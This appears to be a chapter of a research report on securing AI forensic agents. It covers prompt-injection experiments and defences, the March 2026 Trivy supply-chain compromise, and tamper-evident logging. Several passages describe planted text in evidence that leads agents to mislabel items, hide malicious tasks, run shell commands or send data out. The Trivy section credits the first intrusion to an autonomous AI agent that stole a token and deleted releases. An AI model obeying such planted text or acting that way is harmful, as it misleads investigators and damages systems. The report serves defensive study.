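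An attack that failed in all 50 trials could still work. If its true success rate were 5%, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no successes. More casual wording did not always make models more vulnerable, since Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted every attack with the most casual request.

### Why a fixed format worked better here than on logs

Nakajima attributes the low rates to the fixed format and clear objectives, which left the model less room to change its answer or its task. In Pandey and Bhujang's log test, the most effective planted texts still misled the model on 33% of classifications and 38% of summaries, even with restricted output. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap.

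Nakajima's planted text told the model to reply with a particular sentence, which the required format had no place for. Pandey and Bhujang's attacks could succeed if the model answered "benign", a label their restricted format allowed. An attacker who knew Nakajima's format could try to change the field that records whether anything is suspicious, but Nakajima did not test this.

The restrictions also applied at different times. Pandey and Bhujang constrained the answer after the model had generated it, whereas Nakajima gave the model the form at the start and required it to list reasons, indicators and notable tasks. Having to list evidence may have kept the model's attention on the malicious task.

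The model may instead have reached the right answer by copying an example, without resisting the attack. The fixed-format request included a completed example in which the answer was "suspicious" and the evidence included a program called update.exe, the same name as the program in the demonstrations' planted task. Changing the example to a harmless computer would have tested this, but Nakajima reports no such comparison. The more detailed steps in the same request could also explain the result.

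Kim, Kim and Min (2026) found that requiring a structured answer does not reliably protect a system against planted instructions. They had a system based on GPT-4o assign a suspicion label, a risk level and an issue type to each of 300 invented messages, and its suspicion labels were nearly perfect. They then made 9,000 versions of the messages with planted instructions, and the system gave the label the attacker wanted in 31.3% of them.

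The attack made harmless messages look suspicious 54.1% of the time, but made suspicious messages look normal only 8.5% of the time. The difference matters because someone could try to frame a suspect by sending messages to their phone, without needing access to the device. But a strange instruction may make a harmless message look suspicious whatever it asks for, so some of the 54.1% might not come from the agent following the instruction.

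Kim and colleagues reduced the overall attack success rate to 0.6% by telling the model to treat the evidence as untrusted data, without making its labels for clean messages less accurate. This is a far better result than Pandey and Bhujang got from marking log fields, but the attacks and models differed, and neither study let an attacker revise the text after seeing the defence. Such an instruction takes little effort to add and is worth using, but an examiner shouldn't assume that it will reduce every attack's success rate to 0.6%.

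### What permissions and isolation can stop

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. In Velociraptor, a user with the investigator role can start ordinary collections from other computers but cannot run shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system), which require a separate permission that only administrators have. Administrators can also limit a connected program to the permissions its usual queries need. The server checks these permissions, so a planted instruction cannot bypass them even if the model follows it.

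Nakajima's most damaging demonstrations assumed that the agent had administrator access, and the investigator role would have blocked them. But people who install an agent may give it more access than it needs. For example, the setup instructions for *Velociraptor MCP Server*, which connects agents to Velociraptor, include creating an account with the administrator role.

Even an investigator's account carries some risk, because it can collect memory and password databases. An agent that only needs to analyse existing results could use the reader role, which doesn't allow new collections.

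Network isolation stops the agent from contacting a suspect's server, even if the agent has a tool for opening web addresses. If the laboratory needs some network services, such as a licence server, a firewall can allow only those. The table shows how these two defences would affect the demonstrated attacks.

| Attack | Least privilege | Network isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Model relabels photographs | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
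| Agent writes a false error report | Stops it if the agent cannot write files | Doesn't stop it |
| Agent alerts the suspect through the web | Stops it if the agent has no web tool | Stops it |
| Agent hides a malicious task or accuses a harmless one | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Agent runs shell commands through Velociraptor | Stops it if the agent lacks that permission | May cut the attacker's connection, but the command can still run |
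| Agent sends data to an outside service | Stops it if the agent cannot use that function | Stops it |

Isolation also limits the choice of model. A laboratory that blocks all outside connections can't use a model on a vendor's servers, so it has to run one locally. Nakajima concentrated on open models partly for this reason, and the one used in the demonstrations, Qwen3-235B, failed almost every time with the looser requests. A laboratory that keeps its data in-house may therefore end up with a model that is easier to fool. It could instead allow a connection only to a trusted model provider, but case data would then leave the building.

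Approval prompts are a weaker safeguard. An agent may make dozens of requests during one analysis, and the examiner has to judge each one. LM Studio asks for approval by default, but it also lets the examiner allow every tool with one click. An examiner who has already approved thirty harmless searches may well do that.

If an agent needs to save notes, Breitinger and colleagues recommend a tool that can write only to a subfolder of the case, with limits on how large its files can be or how often it can write them. This would contain the damage from the second attack, but the false error report could still fit within the limits.

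### Protecting the conclusion

Neither defence protects the agent's conclusion, because a model can reach a false conclusion just by reading the evidence and writing an answer, and an investigation cannot take away either permission. Other permissions can be restricted. According to *mulder dfir*, the forensic agent of that name has no shell or network access and must cite a recorded tool call for every finding. The citations make invented evidence easier to catch, but in the rhinoceros attack the model could have met this requirement by citing the real tool call that returned the false note.

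Nakajima also recommends that a person use a checklist to review whether the agent's responses follow the required format, contain suspicious commands, or go beyond the expected scope. These checks help catch an agent that has started to act for an attacker, but they would miss a false report of "no threat" that has the right format, contains no commands and stays within scope.

The reviewer has to look at the evidence as well as the agent's answer. In the first demonstration, this meant opening two photographs. In Nakajima's, it meant reading the list of scheduled tasks, which still included the malicious task and its strange settings. A real disk may hold hundreds of thousands of files, so nobody can check them all this way.

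Breitinger and colleagues propose working out the perception gaps for each laboratory's own software, which would show where a person needs help from another tool. If the model receives no images, for example, an examiner should not accept its answers about what photographs show. They also suggest testing the setup with a known harmless injection before processing real evidence. They advise treating a model's output as a hypothesis to verify until somebody tests the commercial products, especially when the output lists no findings.

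## Trivy, March 2026: a security scanner replaced by its attackers

On 19 March 2026, attackers published a version of Trivy, a free security scanner, that stole passwords and cloud keys from the computers that ran it. They had taken over the release process of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, so the malicious version reached users as an ordinary update. They did not plant anything in the files that Trivy examines.

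### Why build systems trust a scanner

Trivy lists the software components in a program or a container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run) and reports any with known security flaws. It can also look for unsafe settings and for passwords left in the code. *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice* (Hirschberg, 2026) reports more than 100 million downloads of Trivy from Docker Hub, a public library of container images.

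Many companies run Trivy from a build system, which assembles and tests a program whenever a developer changes the code. On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, a file called a workflow lists the steps of each build. A step can call an "action", a ready-made component that somebody else maintains. Aqua supplies trivy-action, which runs the scanner, and setup-trivy, which installs it. More than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action.

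A build often has to download private code, upload the finished program and install it in a cloud account, and each step needs a password or key. The scanner needs few of these credentials, but it usually runs in the same job, where any program can access them. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that some common ways of running Trivy also effectively give it full control of the host computer.

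### The February intrusion

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the start of the attack to late February, when someone exploited a badly configured workflow to extract a privileged access token, a string that software uses in place of a password. The workflow had access to the project's secrets while running code that strangers had proposed. Hirschberg identifies the intruder as an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw. The agent deleted Trivy's past releases and, according to Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot*, renamed the code repository and put an empty one in its place.

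Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. According to its GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and an attacker with a still-valid token could have copied the new secrets during that time. The advisory offers this only as a possible explanation for the second attack. Aqua could have closed the gap by revoking every old credential before issuing new ones, though builds would have failed in the meantime.

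### The malicious release

The attackers used Aqua's own release process to build the malicious version, 0.69.4. The advisory and Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, describe the steps:

1. The attackers created a commit, a recorded change to the code, under the name of a real Trivy maintainer. It altered the release workflow so that the step that normally fetches Trivy's source code called an impostor, and it switched off a validation check.
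2. They labelled this commit v0.69.4, which automatically started the release process.
3. The impostor step downloaded malicious source code onto the temporary build machine from a web address that resembled Aqua's.
4. The release process built the program, logged in to the usual distribution services with Aqua's credentials, and published it.

The attackers added the malicious source code to a separate branch of Trivy for a version 0.70.0, which they never managed to release. They never added it to the main branch, so a reviewer reading the scanner's source there would not have found it.

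The attackers also redirected the version tags of the two actions. A tag is a label, such as 0.34.2, that points to a particular commit, and anyone with write access can normally move it. Workflows that referred to a redirected tag ran the attackers' code at the next build, even though nobody had edited the workflows. To disguise the change in trivy-action, the attackers gave each new commit the author, date and message of the one it replaced. But a commit dated 2021 followed directly from one dated March 2026, which is impossible. Another trace similarly contradicted the forged Rich header in Olympic Destroyer.

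Aqua's advisory lists 76 of 77 trivy-action tags as redirected, along with all seven setup-trivy tags. For trivy-action, Proulx counts 75 of 76, and one passage of Aqua Security's longer account also gives 75. All three sources agree that 0.35.0 was the only trivy-action tag not redirected. According to the advisory, a GitHub feature that locks published releases protected it. The longer account also gives another explanation, that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their forgeries.

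In trivy-action, the malicious code ran before the genuine scan. Microsoft (2026) reports that the workflows completed successfully with the expected output. An operator who compared Trivy's findings with another scanner's would probably have found nothing wrong, because the attackers had not changed the scanning code.

### The cleanup and the later images

Three days later, on 22 March, the attackers uploaded container images numbered 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub with credentials they had stolen separately. GitHub had no corresponding releases. The same day, the attackers made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public.

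Accounts differ on how long users were exposed. The table compares the times in Aqua's advisory with conflicting details from Docker, Proulx and Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*. All times are in UTC.

| Component | Exposure according to Aqua's advisory | Conflicting detail |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to about 21:42 | Aqua deleted the Docker Hub image at 22:20 (Docker) |
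| trivy-action | 19 March, about 17:43, to 20 March, about 05:40 | The compromise began at about 18:45 (Sharma) |
| setup-trivy | 19 March, about 17:43 to 21:44 | The attackers rewrote releases between 22:06 and 22:08 (Proulx) |
| Images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43, to 23 March, about 01:40 | Aqua deleted them at 01:26 (Docker) |

Some of these differences are unimportant. The advisory's 17:43 is the time of the earliest suspicious activity in Aqua's audit log, and the first tag may have moved at a different time. But one difference could matter to users. Docker reports that the attackers pointed the "latest" tag back at malicious content at 03:26 on 20 March, after Aqua's first cleanup, and it treats anyone who downloaded "latest" between 19 and 23 March as possibly exposed. The advisory lists no exposure for that tag between the two waves. A user who is unsure is safer going by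 the longer period, since replacing a few extra passwords takes little effort.

The attackers also interfered with the response. They used Aqua's automated account to delete the online discussion in which users were sharing evidence. When a new discussion opened, 47 automated accounts filled it with generic praise within 12 seconds. Sharma credits a user who copied technical details from the first discussion before it was deleted.

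A comment in the malware names its author as TeamPCP, a group researchers already knew for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua acknowledges that the comment could be a false flag but finds the attribution plausible because the malware resembles the group's earlier tools.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, one of the users, received a compromised version of Trivy through its normal software updates. *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, describes what followed.

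On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The account was part of the system behind the europa.eu websites, and the key also gave management rights over other Commission accounts. The attackers used the key to search for more credentials the same day. They also attached a new access key to an existing user to make their activity harder to notice.

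The attackers took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, or 340 gigabytes uncompressed. The data concerned up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, 42 of them internal and at least 29 of them other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and 51,992 files related to outgoing email. Most of those files were automatic notifications with little content, but some may have included messages submitted by members of the public. ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money by threatening to publish stolen data, released the data on 28 March. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved to other accounts or altered any website.

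The Commission's security operations centre first received alerts on 24 March, about possible misuse of Amazon's programming interfaces, a possible account compromise and an unusual amount of network traffic. All three concerned activity in the cloud account or on the network, outside the scanner. The next day, the Commission shut off the stolen key and the new keys.

CERT-EU has high confidence, based on strong circumstantial evidence, that the attackers got in through Trivy. The timing matched, the malware looked for AWS credentials, and the Commission was using a compromised version. The first alert came late, five days after the intrusion according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), and Aqua had published guidance for users on 20 March. Replacing the stolen key that day might not have been enough, because the attackers could have kept using a key they had created. The Commission would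 also have had to look for new keys.

### Movable tags and fixed hashes

A workflow can refer to an action by the hash of a commit instead of a tag. Git, which stores the code, computes this hash from the code and its history, so nobody can point it at different code. Workflows that used the hash of a safe version of trivy-action did not run the attackers' code, and neither did users who had chosen a safe container image by its hash.

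Referring to trivy-action by hash did not protect every user. Versions from before 9 April 2025 called setup-trivy by tag, so a user who referred to one of them by hash could still receive malicious code through setup-trivy. In k8gb, an open-source project, an automatic dependency updater proposed changing the hash of trivy-action to the malicious one, and a build then ran that version. Sharma lists this among the detected cases. The attackers also referred to their own impostor step by hash, which made the change to Trivy's release workflow look like a security improvement.

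A fixed hash therefore protects a user who has already chosen a good version, but it cannot show whether 0.69.4 is good, because a malicious program has a hash too. GitHub's lock on published releases has the same weakness. It protected Trivy 0.69.3, but GitHub also displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the redirected trivy-action tags. Aqua Security suggests that the attackers may have published locked releases to preserve their changes.

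### Signatures

A digital signature lets a user check that a file came from a particular signer and has not changed since. Signers traditionally keep a secret key for years, but Trivy mainly uses a newer method without a long-term key. During a release, GitHub confirms which workflow is running, a certificate authority issues a certificate naming that workflow, and the signature ties the certificate to the file. The user can then run the command in Trivy's *Signature Verification* to check that the certificate names Trivy's official release workflow and the expected version tag.

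Both would have been correct for 0.69.4, because the official workflow ran for a tag called v0.69.4. The advisory lists a signature among the malicious container images but does not report whether it passed verification. It probably would have, because the changes to the workflow file affected how the process fetched and validated the code, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they affected signing. CERT-EU advises organisations to verify signatures on tool updates, but doing so would probably not have protected the Commission from this release.

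Aqua also signs Trivy's Linux packages with a traditional key. Proulx found that the release process wrote this key to disk unencrypted, where the impostor step could read it, and that Aqua had used the same key since 2019. Anyone who copied the key could sign other packages in Aqua's name until users stopped accepting the key.

Signatures would have been more useful against the rest of the attack. The attackers uploaded images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 without running the release workflow, so those images should have failed a signature check. The redirected tags pointed to unsigned commits, whereas GitHub had signed the original commits when maintainers merged them through its website. A build system that required signed commits would have rejected the unsigned ones. Proulx argues that requiring signed commits for releases would also have stopped 0.69.4. It would have stopped the attack as carried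 out, but attackers who controlled an account that could merge changes might have got GitHub to sign their commits too.

### Build provenance

A finished program's provenance is a signed record of its source repository, commit and build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used framework for such records. The Trivy maintainer knqyf263 (2026, *ci*) added them to the release workflow on 12 March, a week before the attack. It is unclear whether version 0.69.4 carried one.

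If it did, the record would have been accurate even though the program was malicious. This happened two months later to TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. Security Horror's *Provenance Theatre* (2026) describes malicious TanStack packages whose valid records correctly named the official release workflow and the main branch. The records showed where the packages came from, but users had taken them as evidence that the packages were safe.

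SLSA's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) argues that users are better protected if they require a specific builder and repository instead of accepting any valid record. This would expose a package from an unusual source, such as Trivy's later Docker images. It also notes that the main route into TanStack was a poisoned cache, a store of files that one build leaves for the next, and that SLSA's third level requires build systems to keep caches separate. That requirement would not have stopped Trivy's attackers, who used stolen credentials to start the release.

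A stricter rule might have caught version 0.69.4. Proulx found that the commit behind it was not on any branch of Trivy's code. A provenance record names the commit, so a user's software could look it up and reject any release whose commit is not on a branch that requires review. The attackers would then have had to get their change through that review or find a credential that could bypass it.

### Public signing logs

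The signing service also enters each signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The log records that a signature exists and when the service received it, so the entry for 0.69.4 would not have identified that version as malicious.

Aqua could still have used the log to set up an alert for any signature under its name that no maintainer had planned, which might have shortened the three hours the release was available. The log also helped users decide after the attack which older versions to trust. The advisory gives commands for checking that the signatures on version 0.69.2 date from 1 March. If an attacker had replaced that version on 19 March and signed the replacement through the normal service, the signatures would have had a later date.

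Moving a tag leaves no entry in the signing log. Proulx notes that it also leaves no create or delete event in GitHub Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. To detect the redirected tags, someone would have had to record where each one pointed and check regularly for changes.

### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if different people building from the same source code get exactly the same file. An independent group can then rebuild each release and compare hashes. This is the one check here that should have exposed 0.69.4 even though the attackers controlled the official process, because the malicious code was added during the build and was absent from the published source.

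Homebrew, a system for installing software on Macs, builds Trivy from source with its own instructions. It automatically accepted version 0.69.4, but the program it produced was clean, even though nobody at Homebrew had to recognise the attack. Proulx first reported the opposite, then corrected the article. The clean build did not lead anyone to discover the attack, because Homebrew did not compare it with Aqua's build.

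The comparison works only if an untampered build gives the same result every time. Many builds don't, because the compiler may record the date or a folder name, and a mismatch then proves little. The rebuilder also needs instructions separate from the release workflow, because someone who reran Trivy's altered workflow would have downloaded the malicious code again and might have got a perfect match. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious code in the published source, or a compiler that secretly inserts code into what it builds.

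Some companies sell this independence. Chainguard builds its images from source, outside the original developers' release systems, and its *Secure-by-default* presents this as a reason its customers escaped the attack. Docker makes a similar case for its own rebuilt images. Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, but the Homebrew result supports it.

| Check | Trivy 0.69.4 | Redirected trivy-action tags | Images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 |
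|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of an earlier, safe version | Keeps the user on the safe version | Avoids them, with the exceptions above | Keeps the user on the safe version |
| Signature | Probably passes | Commit signature is missing | Should fail |
| Provenance from the official workflow | Probably passes, if the record exists | Does not apply, because the action is a script | Should fail |
| Public signing log | Contains an unplanned entry, if someone looks | Contains nothing | Should contain no official entry |
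| Independent rebuild | Should expose it | Does not apply | No official source to rebuild |

Scanning Trivy with another product would not have been a good substitute. As Docker explains, vulnerability scanners look for components with known flaws, and the malicious Trivy did not depend on a known flaw.

### Applying zero trust to the scanner

Many organisations gave Trivy access because it ran inside the build system, came from a respected company and had worked well for years. Under zero trust, those reasons are not enough. Most of the checks above would have let version 0.69.4 through, so a defender also has to limit what a malicious scanner can do.

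**Minimal permissions** limited what the compromised actions could expose. Sharma and colleagues at StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, searched the records of 767 popular public repositories that used the two actions. They found 45 that had run a compromised version, but only five in which the affected job gave the action access to custom secrets such as cloud keys. The others exposed at most the temporary token that GitHub gives every job. The search did not cover projects that ran Trivy without the actions. A scanner can usually run in its own job with read access to the code and no other credentials, and a later job can do the upload. By contrast, at least 33 workflows used the token of Aqua's automated account, which could write to several repositories.

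**Short-lived credentials** reduce the time an attacker has. The Commission's key still worked on 25 March, six days after the theft. Microsoft recommends fetching secrets only when a job needs them and running each job on a fresh machine. But the malware searched the build machine's memory while the job was running, so it would have found even a temporary key. A short lifetime works best together with narrow permissions, because an attacker can use a one-hour key to create a permanent one if its permissions allow it. The Commission's attackers did create new keys.

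**Restricted outbound traffic** could have kept the stolen data from leaving. A scanner needs to connect to only a few addresses, such as the one that supplies its list of known flaws. StepSecurity's product compares each build's connections with earlier ones, and it flagged the attackers' address in several projects because no previous build had contacted it. In blocking mode, it would have stopped the connection. But the malware could fall back on creating a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploading the data there, and few build systems can block GitHub. This fallback needed a token with broader rights than GitHub's default token, so whether blocking the attackers' address was enough also depended on the token's permissions.

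**Monitoring of the tool itself** looks for behaviour that its job does not require. A vulnerability scanner does not need to read the memory of the program running the build, and both StepSecurity and Microsoft detected related activity. CERT-EU now recommends alerts for unexpected access to secrets and connections to unknown addresses. A baseline of past behaviour is less useful for a newly installed tool, whose first recorded run may already be malicious. The monitoring program also needs extensive access and could become a target itself. Within days of the Trivy release, the attackers compromised KICS, another security scanner. Records kept by the cloud provider, like those that probably helped alert the Commission, are harder for a compromised build tool to change.

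The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, had allowed them to use any action from a creator that GitHub had verified. According to its *Trivy Security Incident*, the foundation suspended that permission during the investigation, required projects to request approval for the actions they needed, and warned that some builds would fail. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on behalf of the maintainers and announced a full replacement of Aqua's credentials, a more secure release process and closer monitoring of that process.

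## Tamper-evident records of an investigation

An examiner who doubts an AI agent's conclusion will want to know what the agent read and did. But an intruder, or an agent following planted instructions, may be able to edit the record of the investigation. Trivy's attackers deleted a discussion of their attack, and the code Signal described could have rewritten forensic reports. A tamper-evident record would at least let other people detect such edits.

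Breitinger and colleagues' rhinoceros demonstration makes a convenient example. The model wrongly answered that a disk held no pictures of rhinos, because it had read a planted note. Suppose the examiner's software had kept this simplified record:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of the disk image |
| 2 | Model, version and settings |
| 3 | Standing instructions and the examiner's question |
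| 4 | Request to list the files |
| 5 | List that Autopsy returned |
| 6 | Request to read the note, with the examiner's approval |
| 7 | Text of the note |
| 8 | Model's answer |

An accomplice with access to the laboratory's computer later replaces the text in entry 7 with a shopping list, to hide why the model was wrong. The change might leave no trace in an ordinary log.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so entry 8 includes the hash of entry 7. If someone changes only entry 7, its hash will no longer match the one in entry 8. A program can check the whole log by recomputing the hashes in order and reporting the first mismatch.

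However, anyone can compute a hash. The accomplice could change entry 7, work out its new hash and write that into entry 8. Deleting entry 8 is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log of AI agents' actions, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the entire log, only a hash stored elsewhere can expose the change. If the laboratory had sent the hash of entry 8 to the court on the day of the analysis, the court could have used it to detect later changes to any of the eight entries.

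### Keys that the computer destroys

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a scheme for a computer that an attacker might take over before it could send its log anywhere. It works as follows:

1. The computer shares a random secret key, A₁, with a trusted machine and then starts the log.
2. For each entry, it extends a hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the chain's latest hash. Nobody can compute a valid code without the key.
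3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, so Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 8 finds only A₉. A hash function can't be run backwards, so A₉ does not reveal A₈ or A₇, and the intruder cannot compute a valid code for a false entry 7. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can derive every later key and check the whole log.

The intruder can delete entries 7 and 8 but cannot forge replacements or end the log early with a valid closing entry. The trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

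The scheme also cannot protect anything written after the takeover, because the intruder then has the current key. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message from the same year in which Kelsey repeated the warning that the logs work only if the machine can be trusted when it writes them. If a reliable connection is available, it is simpler to send each entry to the trusted machine immediately.

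The journal version is titled *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999), but the scheme has a drawback in a court case. Whoever controls the trusted machine knows A₁ and could forge the whole log. If the police laboratory runs both machines, the defence still has to trust the laboratory.

### The history tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the organisation keeping the log might be dishonest from the beginning. Its history tree is a version of the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The log keeper signs and publishes a new root as the log grows.

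For the eight entries above, the tree has 15 hashes. H7 is the hash of entry 7, H78 is the hash of H7 and H8 together, and so on.

| Level | Hashes | Changes if someone alters entry 7 | Needed to prove that entry 7 is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entries | H1 to H8 | H7 | H8 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H78 | H56 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 | H5678 | H1234 |
| Root | H12345678 | H12345678 | None, because the checker already has it |

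To prove that entry 7 is in the log, the log keeper supplies the entry and the three hashes in the last column. The checker hashes the entry to get H7, combines it with H8 to get H78, combines that with H56 to get H5678, and combines that with H1234 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the entry is genuine. The shopping list would produce a different root. The checker doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which is useful if they contain private material from a seized device.

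Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries contains about twenty hashes. In Crosby and Wallach's test on 80 million log entries, a proof was about 3 kilobytes. With an ordinary hash chain, it might have been 800 megabytes, because the checker would have needed every hash between the entry and the end of the log.

A second kind of proof shows that nobody has rewritten the earlier part of a log. Suppose the defence's expert saved the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. When the log reaches eight entries, the log keeper supplies H5678, and the expert combines it with the saved root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed. For other log sizes, the proof may need a few more hashes.

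Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree to prove that search results are complete. Suppose the software flags every entry in which a tool returned an error. Each higher hash carries a flag if any entry below it is flagged, and the hashes cover the flags. The log keeper can return all the flagged entries and show that the branches it left out contain none. This would help a defence expert who wanted every failed search but had no right to read the whole log. The method works only if the software flagged the entries correctly when it added them.

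### Why outside witnesses must compare copies

A dishonest log keeper could maintain two trees, one with the triceratops note in entry 7 and another with the shopping list. The keeper gives one root to the prosecution and the other to the defence. Every proof either side requests will be correct, because each tree is consistent with itself. The two sides can discover the deception only by comparing roots.

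Crosby and Wallach require the people who add entries to pass the signed roots they receive to independent auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. The auditors exchange roots and ask the log keeper to prove that they all belong to the same history. If nobody checks a particular root, the log keeper can falsify the entries it covers without being detected.

The best-known system of this type is Certificate Transparency. A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, so someone who obtains a false one can impersonate the site. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, explain that certificate issuers submit certificates to one or more logs, which return signed timestamps. Site owners can search the public logs for certificates they never requested. According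 to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

In a comparison of these data structures, Google distinguishes checks that any user's software can do efficiently from full audits, which require the entire dataset. It expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to perform full audits.

A laboratory can publish the roots, even though it can't publish the contents of a seized laptop the way certificate logs publish certificates. It could email each day's root to the court and the defence. This would expose two versions of the record if the recipients kept the emails and compared them.

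### Measurements on agent records

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these protections on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often a checking program detected each kind of tampering as they added protections.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and hash trees | Chain, trees and roots stored outside |
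|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the final entry. The results in the middle column would probably be worse against a real intruder, because the simulated attacker altered entries without recomputing the hashes that depended on them. Someone who controlled the whole log could rebuild both the chain and the trees. The outside copy of the root protects against that.

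Bindschaedler and colleagues stored the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They calculated that storing one root for every 100 actions would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Storing roots more often costs more but gives an intruder less time to rewrite actions before a root covers them. If an agent takes one action a second and a root is stored every 100 actions, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of actions.

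A blockchain is most useful when the parties can't agree on who should hold the roots. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a public log or a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree. Most criminal cases already have a court that could hold the roots.

Recording each action took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. An agent's tool calls usually take far longer than that, so the added time is not a good reason to leave the protections out.

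### What to record

Another examiner who wanted to repeat an AI-run investigation would need at least the following:

- **Evidence hashes** identify the exact copy of the disk or logs that the agent examined.
- **The model's version and settings** identify what produced the answers. For a model that runs in the laboratory, the record can include a hash of the model file.
- **Instructions** include the vendor's standing prompt and the exact wording of the examiner's questions, which made a large difference in Nakajima's test.
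- **Tool calls** should include the exact details sent and the version of the tool.
- **Raw results** are whatever the tool returned, before the model summarised it.
- **Human approvals** should include who approved an action and what the screen told them about it.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format that covers most of this list. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) adds that the record should include refusals, blocked actions, errors and timeouts, because a record of successes alone can't show that the safeguards ever worked.

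The proposals disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele include it where it is available, partly so that reviewers can look for inconsistencies between what a model wrote and what it did. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it may contain private material, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The reasoning is probably worth keeping for forensic work. In one of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, investigators could not have learned from the tool calls alone that the model's reasoning mentioned a suspected attack.

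Giving each kind of information its own field also makes the record easier to search. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant. A search of the proper field returned only that entry.

A complete record contains a lot of private data, which the law sometimes requires the laboratory to delete. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the contents, so an administrator can erase the contents without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each action with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions can receive the keys to those three and read no others.

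### Replaying the investigation

The tool calls are the easiest part of an investigation to replay. The same version of Autopsy should return the same text for the same file on the same disk image. If the replayed text differs from the record, either the record is false or the original tool was not working properly. This check works without a hash chain, but only if the evidence has not changed. An agent connected to Velociraptor reads running computers, whose memory will have changed by the next day. For those investigations, the saved raw results may be the only evidence left.

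The model is harder to replay. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to the same question. A provider may also change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In slides from a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, one presenter wrote that "Agents can't be replayed" and that evidence therefore has to be an exact copy of the data, made at the time of the action (IETF, 2026).

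Repeated runs can help explain a model's mistake. Suppose a model wrongly answered "no rhinos", and an examiner gives it the same recorded instructions and results 50 times. If it answers "no rhinos" 45 times, the original answer was typical. The examiner can then remove the note suspected of misleading the model and run the test again. If "no rhinos" becomes much rarer, the note probably caused the mistake.

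If the model never gives the recorded answer in 50 runs, someone may have altered the record, or the original run may have used a different model or settings. The recorded answer could also be a rare one that the 50 runs missed.

The examiner should also supply the recorded tool results at each step instead of letting the agent search again. Otherwise, one different choice near the start could lead the agent to different files, and the two investigations would no longer be comparable. No one seems to have published a measurement of how consistently forensic agents behave when replayed this way.

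A person can compare the model's answer with the raw results without running the model. In the rhinoceros case, entries 4 to 7 would show that the model had received a note but no photographs.

### Proposed standards

The IETF's main work in this area is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), which generalises Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statements. Its architecture, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, became an internet standards document in June 2026. Someone signs a statement and submits it to a log, which checks the signature, adds the statement and returns a receipt. The document's sample receipt comes from a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, like the proof for entry 7 above.

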